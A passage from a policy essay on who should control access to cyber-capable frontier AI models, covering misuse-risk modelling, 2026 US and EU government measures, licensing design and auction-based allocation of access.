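The window scores highest at the baseline, but only narrowly. Its best length is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. The developer still publishes the weights when the window ends, so even this result supports eventual broad access. The low score for minimally restricted weights comes largely from the assumption that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, although sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards.

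The shares reflect the input ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. Safeguarded open weights come first in all three sets, but only narrowly with the wider ranges, at 33.4%.

The next table shows how the share for controlled access changes between the lowest and highest quarters of an input's range.

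| Input | Controlled access best, lowest quarter | Controlled access best, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Attackers' speed in finding substitutes, relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Other benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Possible one-time losses under controlled access, such as a break-in at the provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |

The attackers' speed is central to the argument for broad access, but it matters less here than opportunistic misuse or the other benefits. Those benefits can be large. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. But most of that saving goes to Revolut, and it doesn't reduce the harm to someone whose hospital records are stolen.

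None of the four policies in Commey's model matches OpenAI's proposal to give many defenders access to a hosted model while keeping access restricted. Under the controlled-access policy, few defenders get access, and the weights are published when the window ends. A rough substitute for OpenAI's proposal is to let those defenders keep their access forever and never publish the weights. With Commey's formulas and baseline values, this policy scores about −0.95, better than all four, even if the yearly loss from delay never ends.

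That calculation assumes that the gate stops 96% of the opportunistic misuse that would follow minimally restricted release. If about 11% got through, the defender-first window would be better again. OpenAI's approach therefore looks good in this model as long as it can admit thousands of people and still stop about 90% of opportunistic misuse.

### Casual misuse and permanent copies

The best reply to the case for broad access is that it focuses on the wrong attackers. An intelligence agency may lose little when a developer withholds a model, but a teenager who wants to break into a school's computers may have no comparable tool unless the developer publishes the weights. Attackers like the teenager probably far outnumber state agencies, and small defenders are likely to be among their easiest targets.

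CrowdStrike researchers said in October 2026 that hackers had used an open DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This supports Saxe's claim that attackers have alternatives to closed models. But the hackers had this model because its developer had published it, so the attacks are also evidence against publishing a more capable one.

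Substitutes may also become scarcer. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of their latest models and that Alibaba had released its newest Qwen model without publishing its weights. The Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If other developers also hold back, restricting an American model would delay attackers for longer, but people could still use the open models they have already downloaded.

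Guillaume Princen of Anthropic said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". According to Cybernews, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replied that everyone can see the flaws in an open model, so people can fix them. His reply addresses flaws in the model itself, but not the risk that someone will use a sound model to attack a target such as a hospital.

Some supporters of open models have started to reconsider. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw "Black October", a wave of critical software flaws that came to light that month, as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. His best guess was that more people and resources were going into patching, and he took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working. A long list of disclosed flaws fits that interpretation, since defenders need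 to know about flaws to fix them, but it does not show how many of those flaws attackers used first.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that developers are under great pressure to get their checks right before release because nobody can recall published weights. This objection to publishing weights is much weaker against hosted access with open verification.

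Commey represents the permanent losses from safeguarded open weights as a one-time loss of 0.38, an illustrative figure. At the baseline, controlled access would beat immediate safeguarded release if this loss were about 0.73, though the defender-first window would still beat both because it postpones the loss. Across the 2,048 combinations, the loss never exceeds 0.65, but it could be far higher for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic.

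## The case for letting a public authority decide

A developer's decision to publish, host or withhold a model affects many people who have no say in it, which is the main argument for giving the decision to a public authority. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities that matter to national security.

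A government may also know things that a company cannot find out. Anthropic can check that an applicant is a registered security firm, but an intelligence agency may know that the firm works for a foreign military. The agency may also know which power companies a hostile state is trying to break into, and so which defenders need a model most urgently. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that companies may have technical expertise governments lack, but that their commercial incentives do not necessarily match public objectives.

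Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of the argument. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he called in June 2026 for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he also wanted the government to have the power to block a model if the tests found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

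Officials may have skewed incentives too. People will blame them for an attack carried out with a model they approved, but few will notice the attacks that wider access would have prevented. In the earlier hypothetical case where a developer preferred a restricted sale, broad release brought $220 million of benefits and $50 million of damage, while the restricted sale brought $110 million of benefits and $10 million of damage. Broad release was therefore $70 million better for society. But if officials counted all of the damage and only a tenth of the benefits, they would see a $28 million loss from broad release and a $1 million gain from the restricted sale. They would choose broad release only if they counted more than about 36% of the benefits.

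### How the US government became a gatekeeper

The White House started by asking Anthropic in spring 2026 not to expand access to Mythos, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Hashim. Officials seemed to fear that the model's cyber abilities would reach the wrong people. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. The second concern points to a conflict of interest, because a government that controls access to a scarce model it also uses gains from keeping other users out.

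Anthropic could in theory have refused the request, but this might have worsened an already poor relationship. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, so the request did not keep the programme at its original size for long.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can

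- ask the government whether a model is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get early access

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model even to those partners, so a full review could make chosen defenders wait up to a month longer.

Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Another provision set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. This could help the small defenders that company programmes tend to miss. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

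Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick acted after officials learned of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it took both models offline for everyone.

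On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

That day OpenAI also released its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group at the government's request. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) calls this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. OpenAI shared customers' names with the government and received feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

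OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, businesses and partners abroad. It agreed to the limits because it considered them the best route to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI had judged that Sol did not reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, but said that uncertainty about the model also justified a phased release.

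Commerce lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to tell them quickly about significant safeguard failures and to provide staff and computing power for government tests. DW reports that Lutnick tied the lifting of the controls to commitments by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively.

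A White House official told The Next Web that the government had finished the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Companies can still decline to take part. But the government's influence over individual customers continued after June. In early December, Anthropic was still reviewing every application for its highest cyber tier with the government.

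### A request, an export control and a licence

These steps had very different legal force. A request has no legal force, though a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse. An export control forbids a company to send an item abroad, or to release it to foreigners, without an export licence. A licence to deploy a model would go further, because a developer would need it even to serve American customers in the United States.

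| Step | Legal basis | If the company refused |
|---|---|---|
| Request not to widen access to Mythos, spring | No specific authority | Worse relations with the government |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | The president's authority over federal agencies | No penalty, since review is voluntary |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export control law | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Exemption for approved organisations, 26 June | Partial lifting of the same export control | Penalties for serving foreigners not covered by the exemption |
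| Limits on GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | Request linked to the executive order | No stated penalty |
| Testing framework, August | Executive Order 14409 | No penalty, since testing is voluntary |

Trump's order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Lutnick therefore needed another source of authority, and he used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. Rozenshtein notes that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

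*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

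It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department did not yet have this power.

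The department could reply that users can train a rival model on a model's answers, so granting access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply is weak because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

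Rozenshtein finds the legal authority more plausible. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks, and a model's answers might include such information. This would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all answers, including help with a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein argues that to justify the wider ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough, a point the two sides disputed.

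The order's worldwide scope is another problem. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government some basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. But the regulation names particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it against every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly, a hospital in Toronto would have lost access to Fable 5, even though a criminal in Ohio could have kept using it.

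Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, but that did not settle whether the government could impose similar ones on another model.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act sets out in advance what the European Commission may demand from developers of general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a London defence think tank, cites Articles 91 and 92, which let the Commission require information and documents, evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to help.

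Article 93 also allows the Commission to request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it. The White House's request about Mythos carried no penalty, but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with its request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

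Hurel contrasts this basis in published law with the US threshold, which is classified and applies before release. The European approach has gaps too. She notes that the EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term, and that companies hesitate to give a regulator access.

The Act does not require approval before release or let the Commission choose a model's first customers. This gives developers more freedom but means the Commission may act too late. A company could stop offering a hosted model in Europe within hours of an order, but a recall would do little to contain published weights.

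### Rules that nobody outside could check

Many critics of the US government's actions accept that governments should have some control over dangerous models but object to how officials used it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told *Fortune* that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime", as Roytburg and Nolan report. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the lack of consistent rules, firm limits on state power and public transparency. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, a company cannot tell why officials rejected a customer or what would change their minds.

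Executive Order 14409 does little to fix this. It states that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a small security firm that officials left off a list of trusted partners could not sue under it.

The government could reasonably keep some of the details secret. If it published its exact cyber tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and foreign agencies might learn which attacks worry American officials most. But it could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how to challenge it. Hurel similarly accepts that some criteria may have to remain classified, and asks governments to publish as much of the framework as they can.

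The Commerce Department's conduct also raised suspicions of favouritism. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order, saying it showed the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to place export controls on other models with similar cyber abilities.

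OpenAI also had to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, two weeks later, which weakens the claim that the government was simply punishing Anthropic. However, OpenAI received a request before launch, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw products already in use. The timing could explain part of this difference, since Sol had no ordinary customers yet.

Even fair-minded officials can distort competition when they decide who gets access. Hurel suggests that being named a trusted partner may be commercially valuable. She also notes that Trump has favoured taking government stakes in AI companies, after the US government acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel. A government that owned part of one developer could profit if the developer's rivals were delayed, so it would have the same kind of conflict of interest that public control is supposed to remove.

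### Disputed evidence and excluded allies

Many security experts doubted that the evidence justified the June order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research behind it and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the reported bypass was blocked.

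Officials may have had evidence that they could not publish. Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If the government had secret evidence of such plans, outside experts could not judge the risk from the bypass alone. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Without those details, a company can hardly fix the problem.

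David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a different account. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had reluctantly imposed export controls after the company refused. Anthropic answered that the flaws found with the technique were minor and already known, and that other public models could also find them.

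The episode supports the case for public authority if Sacks is right, because a company kept selling a model that the government considered dangerous. But if Anthropic is right, it shows that a government can shut down a useful product over a minor flaw. An independent body with access to both sides' evidence could have decided who was right, but the letter did not provide for one. An opponent of the shutdown argued in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that export control was the "least answerable instrument" available to the government.

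The order also cut off allies without warning. When Mythos 5 came back on 26 June, only a set of US organisations got it. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign Glasswing partners. Hurel and the Stimson Center both worry that this drives other countries towards Chinese models, and Hurel adds that some will try to build their own. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

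Supporters put the protection of Americans first. The America First Policy Institute praised the controls for keeping the models from adversaries, and said the government should not compromise on safety to improve a company's profits. That is a good reason to deny access to a Chinese intelligence agency, but not to take it away from a British hospital. Lutnick could exempt named organisations in the United States, so he could presumably have done the same for organisations in allied countries.

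Graylin and Rosenwasser think export controls cannot keep frontier AI from spreading abroad. They favour better regulation at home, which they think need not hold back competition. Domestic regulation would at least apply to criminals in the United States, whom export controls do not cover.

### Models the government does not see

The June order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a foreign employee of Anthropic who lost access to Mythos 5 could, in principle, have used a more capable successor inside the company. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that such a successor finished training in late June and faced no controls. Some developers have never released a model, so a system that reviews planned releases would not cover them.

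The institute proposes three ways to close this gap. The government could interpret the voluntary framework as covering models still under development. The president could require leading companies to give agencies access as soon as a new model matches or exceeds the best one they already have. Or companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their internal models can do and how much computing power they devote to them.

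Monthly reports would be the least intrusive option, but officials would depend on tests that companies ran themselves. Officials would learn more from direct access, but it would create a new target for spies, because federal systems would hold sensitive information about many companies' best models. The Congressional Research Service raises this concern even about the existing voluntary scheme. Compulsory access would also need a firm legal basis, and the institute names no law that would let the president require it.

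### What a rule-bound licence would have to specify

A licensing law could give officials power over releases and still limit how they use it. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions about the Anthropic order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks, for example, whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, what would persuade it to restore access and who would make that decision. A good licensing law would settle such questions before officials restricted anything.

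| Element | US practice in June 2026 | What a law would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported bypass for Anthropic; a request before launch for OpenAI | Which measured capabilities require a licence, for every developer |
| Criteria | No published standard for refusing or restoring access | What evidence is needed, and who may use a restricted model |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days for voluntary review; none for the Commerce order | How long officials have, and what happens if they miss the deadline |
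| Appeal | No dedicated procedure; one customer sued | Who can appeal, to whom, and how judges see secret evidence |
| Expiry | "Until further notice" | When a restriction ends unless officials renew it |

The trigger should probably depend on what a model can do, not on who made it. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials have identified the technical features that concern them, the Commerce Department could publish those features in a temporary category of its export control list. Developers would then know in advance whether their models were covered. A law could also apply to internal models by requiring developers to report a dangerous capability when they find it, even if only release requires a licence.

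Anthropic has proposed judging a bypass of a model's safeguards by how much capability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. A licensing authority could reserve immediate suspension for cases that score highly on all four. That would have made a shutdown harder to justify in June, since Anthropic says the reported bypass added nothing to what weaker models could do. Because the company has an interest in such a standard, the authority would have to score cases itself or appoint independent testers.

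A time limit also needs a default for when officials miss the deadline. Automatic approval may let a dangerous model through if the agency is understaffed, while automatic refusal lets officials withhold a model indefinitely by doing nothing. A law could avoid both outcomes by letting the developer serve a small group of vetted defenders after the deadline, while general release still waits for a decision. Hurel asks whether 30 days is the minimum that a cyber review needs or just the period that negotiators could agree on. The Congressional Research Service warns that a review could be too short to identify the risks.

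Appeals would have to be fast. The June controls lasted 18 days, and the only reported lawsuit came on the eleventh day. A court victory a year later would be worth little to a developer that loses customers every day. A law could allow an emergency order for, say, 14 days and require a judge with access to the classified evidence to approve any extension. Excluded users also need a remedy, because a developer may have little reason to spend money defending one small customer, especially when it needs the government's goodwill for its next release.

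A restriction should end unless officials can show that it is still useful, because a limit on one model protects fewer people once other models offer the same capability. Letting a restriction expire is riskier when it stops a developer from publishing weights, because reimposing it would not help once the weights were public. In that case, a law might keep the restriction in place until officials explicitly decide to lift it, and set a deadline for them to decide whether to do so.

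## The case for allocating access by price or auction

Officials and companies that hand-pick the users of a dangerous model have to guess who would put it to good use. An economist might prefer to auction a limited number of places, because any company can claim that it badly needs the model, but it will offer $5 million only if access is worth at least that much to it.

The right payment rule makes honest bidding the best strategy. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on advertising markets, describes a standard rule under which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose access is worth $5 million to a bank. If it bids $4 million, it may lose to a rival's bid of $4.5 million, a price it would have been willing to pay. If it bids $6 million, it may win and have to pay $5.5 million. Its best bid is therefore exactly $5 million.

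An auction also raises money. The first members of Project Glasswing paid little for access, although many of them were among the richest companies in the world. They would have paid more in an auction, and the proceeds could have funded repairs at organisations that did not get access. A developer could keep the money, so this argument is stronger when a public authority runs the sale.

Bidding also leaves less room for favouritism, because lobbying the gatekeeper does not help a company that is outbid. A losing bidder at least knows that someone else offered more.

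No developer appears to have auctioned access to a dangerous capability, so the case for auctions rests on theory. In 2026 companies charged fixed prices and required approval for the stronger versions.

### Being paid not to sell

The losers of an ordinary auction are no worse off than before. But a security firm could lose many of its customers if a rival got exclusive use of the best model. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies sales that harm the would-be buyers who miss out.

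Their main example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Several countries wanted such weapons or the nuclear material in them. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that they would spread. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons and earned a good deal by not selling them. In 1994 it got $350 million in American economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million from President Clinton. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. Ukraine also had another reason to disarm, since maintaining the arsenal would have cost an estimated $5 billion a year or more.

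In the model, a seller has one item that only one buyer can have. A buyer can refuse to take part, but this does not protect it from harm if someone else gets the item. The seller announces in advance that if one buyer refuses, it will sell to whichever other buyer would hurt that buyer most. If everyone knows how much each buyer would gain or lose, the most the seller can earn is

R = W + max(0, π − L)

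W is the sum of the largest loss each buyer could suffer from a sale to someone else. The seller can collect this amount even if it keeps the item, because each buyer will pay to avoid its worst outcome. π is what the item is worth to the buyer who gets it, and L is the loss this sale causes the other buyers. The seller picks the buyer with the highest π − L, and sells only if that difference is not negative.

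Suppose a developer can give one of two companies, A or B, exclusive access to a model. Access is worth 14 to A and less to B, and each company loses 10 if the other gets it. W is then 20, which the developer can earn by threatening each company with a sale to its rival and then withholding the model. If it sells to A, it earns 20 + 14 − 10 = 24. A pays all of this, 14 for the model and 10 to keep it from B. The table also includes a loss of 6 to the public, which does not bid.

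| | Withhold | Sell to A |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | 20 | 24 |
| Company A, after paying | −10 | −10 |
| Company B, after paying | −10 | −10 |
| **Total for developer and companies** | **0** | **4** |
| Public | 0 | −6 |
| **Total for society** | **0** | **−2** |

The developer sells to A because doing so earns it 4 more, although the sale leaves society 2 worse off. Jehiel and colleagues prove that when everyone has full information, the seller's best choice is also the best one for the seller and buyers as a group. Their result doesn't count harm to people outside the auction, so the seller's best choice can still leave society worse off, as it does here.

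Jehiel and colleagues note that their model can also include harm to the seller. If the developer had to bear more than two-thirds of the public's loss, it would earn less than 20 from the sale and would withhold the AI model. A government could also prevent the sale by bidding on the public's behalf. It would pay up to 6, so withholding would earn the developer 26. Society would avoid the loss of 2, but taxpayers would pay 6 to avoid a harm worth 6, so only the developer would gain.

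Both companies end up 10 worse off whatever the developer does. They could avoid this by both refusing to take part, but either could break the boycott and buy the model for slightly less than it was worth to them. Jehiel and colleagues find that such agreements are unstable unless the buyers can pay each other to keep to them.

The developer's income in this example depends on a threat to arm one company against another. A real developer that openly made such a threat would probably face lawsuits and lose the trust of its other customers. The threat is also useless if B can buy a similar model elsewhere, since A would gain nothing by paying to keep this one from B. And if withholding were profitable, developers would have a reason to train dangerous models just to be paid not to release them.

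### What bids do not reveal

Jehiel and colleagues also consider a case in which each buyer knows how much it values the item and how much harm it would do to others, but the seller knows neither. Bids reveal only how much buyers value the item, because the harm a buyer would do to others does not change what it is willing to pay. The seller can therefore take account only of the average harm that buyers cause.

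In a numerical example with two buyers, the item's value to each buyer and the harm that buyer would do to the other are separate random numbers between 0 and 1. The seller earns most by refusing to sell to anyone who values the item at less than 0.75. If buyers did not harm each other, the minimum would be 0.5.

This rule leads to mistakes in both directions. If the higher bidder values the item at 0.8 and would cause 0.95 of harm, the seller sells and the group loses 0.15. If both buyers value the item at 0.7 and would cause no harm, the seller keeps it and the group loses 0.7. An auction of a hacking tool would have the same weakness, because the seller could not tell a criminal from a hospital by their bids if both offered $1 million.

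The seller still earns about 1.11 on average, compared with about 0.42 if buyers did not harm each other. Even a buyer with no chance of winning pays 0.375. Companies might therefore bid high for a dangerous model because they fear its use by others, rather than because they have good uses for it themselves.

### Selling to many users at once

A missile can have only one owner, but a developer can give thousands of users access to a hosted model. If both companies in the earlier example had the model, neither would have an advantage, so access might be worth only 4 to each. But a company that didn't buy access would still lose 10 if its rival did. Each company would therefore pay up to 14, and the developer would earn 28 by selling to both.

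The developer would not even have to threaten anyone, because each company would see that its competitor was about to buy. But if the public loses 6 for each user, selling to both companies means society loses 12 and gains only 8. The developer earns more than it would from an exclusive sale, while society is 4 worse off instead of 2.

Bids for defensive access would instead be too low when users mainly repair shared software, because a company that expects another firm to find the flaws in a widely used program has less reason to pay for its own access. Jehiel and colleagues mention this free-rider problem for items whose sale benefits other buyers. A developer that relied on these bids might decide that hardly anyone needed the model.

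A gatekeeper selling many places also has to decide how many to offer. Computing power limits how many users a developer can serve, but that number may be much larger than the number it can safely supervise.

### When the highest bidder protects few people

A bid depends on both what access is worth to the bidder and how much money the bidder has. Volunteers who maintain a program used by millions may be able to offer almost nothing. Parker and colleagues write the welfare effect of giving an item to a bidder as v + e, where v is its value to the bidder and e is the effect on everyone else. Since e can be a loss of any size, the highest bidder can do unlimited damage.

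The next table gives an invented example with four applicants, in millions of dollars.

| Applicant | Highest bid | Protection of others | Expected damage to others | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker who sells exploits | 12 | 0 | 30 | −18 |
| Bank | 9 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Hospital group | 3 | 15 | 1 | 17 |
| Volunteer maintainers | 2 | 60 | 1 | 61 |

If there are two places, a simple auction gives them to the broker and the bank. Society loses $6 million, when it would have gained $78 million if the places had gone to the hospital group and the maintainers. Changes to the auction can recover most or all of the lost value.

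| Rule for allocating two places | Who gets them | Total for society |
|---|---|---|
| Simple auction | Broker, bank | −6 |
| Auction among vetted applicants | Bank, hospital group | 29 |
| Vetting, with one place reserved for the maintainers | Bank, maintainers | 73 |
| Charge for expected damage, no vetting | Bank, hospital group | 29 |
| Charge for damage and payment for protection | Hospital group, maintainers | 78 |

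Vetting helps most when it keeps out a bidder like the broker, but it also brings back the problems of hand-picking, since someone has to decide who may bid. A gatekeeper could reduce these problems by publishing pass-or-fail criteria, as Anthropic now does for its access tiers, and auctioning access only to bidders who pass.

Reserving places helps defenders who protect many people but have little money. The gatekeeper still has to choose among them, and could do so by estimating how many people depend on their code or by holding a lottery among those who qualify. Each reserved place also leaves one fewer for sale. In the example this is a good trade, because the maintainers' access is worth $61 million to society, compared with $17 million for the hospital group that loses its place.

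If the gatekeeper added a third place and vetted applicants, the bank, the hospital group and the maintainers would all get access, for a total of $90 million. A tight cap is therefore wasteful when vetting works well, but every extra place is a risk if vetting fails and the broker gets in.

A charge for expected damage can exclude the broker even if nobody recognises beforehand that the broker is dangerous. Parker and colleagues propose investigating buyers after a sale and fining them according to the harm they have caused. Bidders who expect a large fine stay away, while the others still have a reason to bid honestly. If only the winners face these charges, and the charges exactly match their effects on others, the auction can in principle produce the best possible allocation. But the gatekeeper would also have to pay users for protecting others, because charging only for damage doesn't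 help the maintainers.

Parker and colleagues tested their idea on simulated auctions, using posts and fact-checking notes from the social network X. They estimated benefits of roughly $1 million to $10 million a month for political advertising on one large platform, but warned that this was only an illustration. Anyone can look at a misleading advertisement after it has run, whereas a break-in is much harder to trace to a particular model and user. The records of a hosted service would help.

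If investigators examine only one buyer in ten, the fine has to be ten times the damage. The broker would face a fine of $300 million and might go bankrupt. Liability for harm has the same weakness. The gatekeeper could demand a deposit before granting access, but small defenders would find it hardest to raise the money. Setting the charge in advance is harder still when the developer and the government disagree about the risk.

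### A price or a cap

A gatekeeper can set a price and admit every vetted applicant who pays it, or set the number of places and let bids determine the price. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, showed in 1974 that this choice makes no difference to a planner who knows everything. Suppose B(q) is the benefit of a quantity q and C(q) is its cost. The best quantity is the one at which

B′(q) = C′(q)

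meaning that one more unit would add as much cost as benefit. The planner can order that quantity directly, or announce a price equal to this shared value and let producers choose the same quantity themselves.

Fixing a price and fixing a quantity lead to different results when the planner is uncertain, because a fixed price leaves the quantity open. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for each flight would encourage the airlines with the lowest costs to fly. But too few planes might come, which would be a disaster, or too many, which would be pointless. The planner should order the number it needs, even though some flights will cost more than necessary.

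Access to a model raises the same problem in reverse, because the danger is admitting too many users. Suppose a gatekeeper does not know whether demand will be weak or strong, and the two are equally likely. A price of $1 million would attract 50 users if demand is weak and 150 if it is strong. Each extra user values access at $10,000 less than the one before. The table shows the average net benefit to society, in millions of dollars, under two assumptions about harm to others.

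| Rule | Every user causes $1 million of damage | First 100 users cause none, each further user causes $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Price of $1 million, no cap | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Price of $1.5 million, no cap | 50 | 100 |
| Auction of 100 places | 50 | 150 |
| Auction of 100 places, minimum bid $1 million | 56.3 | 131.3 |

If every user causes the same damage, a price equal to that damage works best. It admits exactly those users whose gain from access exceeds the damage they do to others, however many there are. An auction of a fixed number of places, such as 100, admits too many users when demand is weak and too few when it is strong.

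In the last column, damage rises sharply once more than 100 organisations have access, perhaps because the developer's staff can't properly monitor more than that. A cap then works much better than a price, because a price low enough to attract users when demand is weak lets in too many users when demand is strong. The higher price avoids this but attracts nobody when demand is weak. A cap with a minimum bid comes second in both columns, so it may suit a gatekeeper who doesn't know which assumption is right.

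A cap is also easier to enforce, since the gatekeeper only has to count accounts, while a price that reflects damage requires an estimate of that damage. Weitzman similarly argues that when mines pollute rivers, it may be impossible to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but fairly easy to check whether a mine has installed the required equipment.

The choice between setting a price and capping the number of users matters less if the planner can correct mistakes quickly. The developer of a hosted model could raise its price or close applications within days if too many people signed up. It cannot correct the mistake this way after handing over the weights, so a cap on the number of recipients is safer than a price. The cap still fails if one recipient publishes the weights.

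### An auction for approval

The best-known proposal to regulate AI by auction concerns developers instead of users. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, have companies compete to make their models comply with a regulator's standard, which could cover safety, privacy or bias. The regulator

1. sets a minimum compliance score, a deadline and a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval
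2. tests the models that developers submit and rejects those below the minimum
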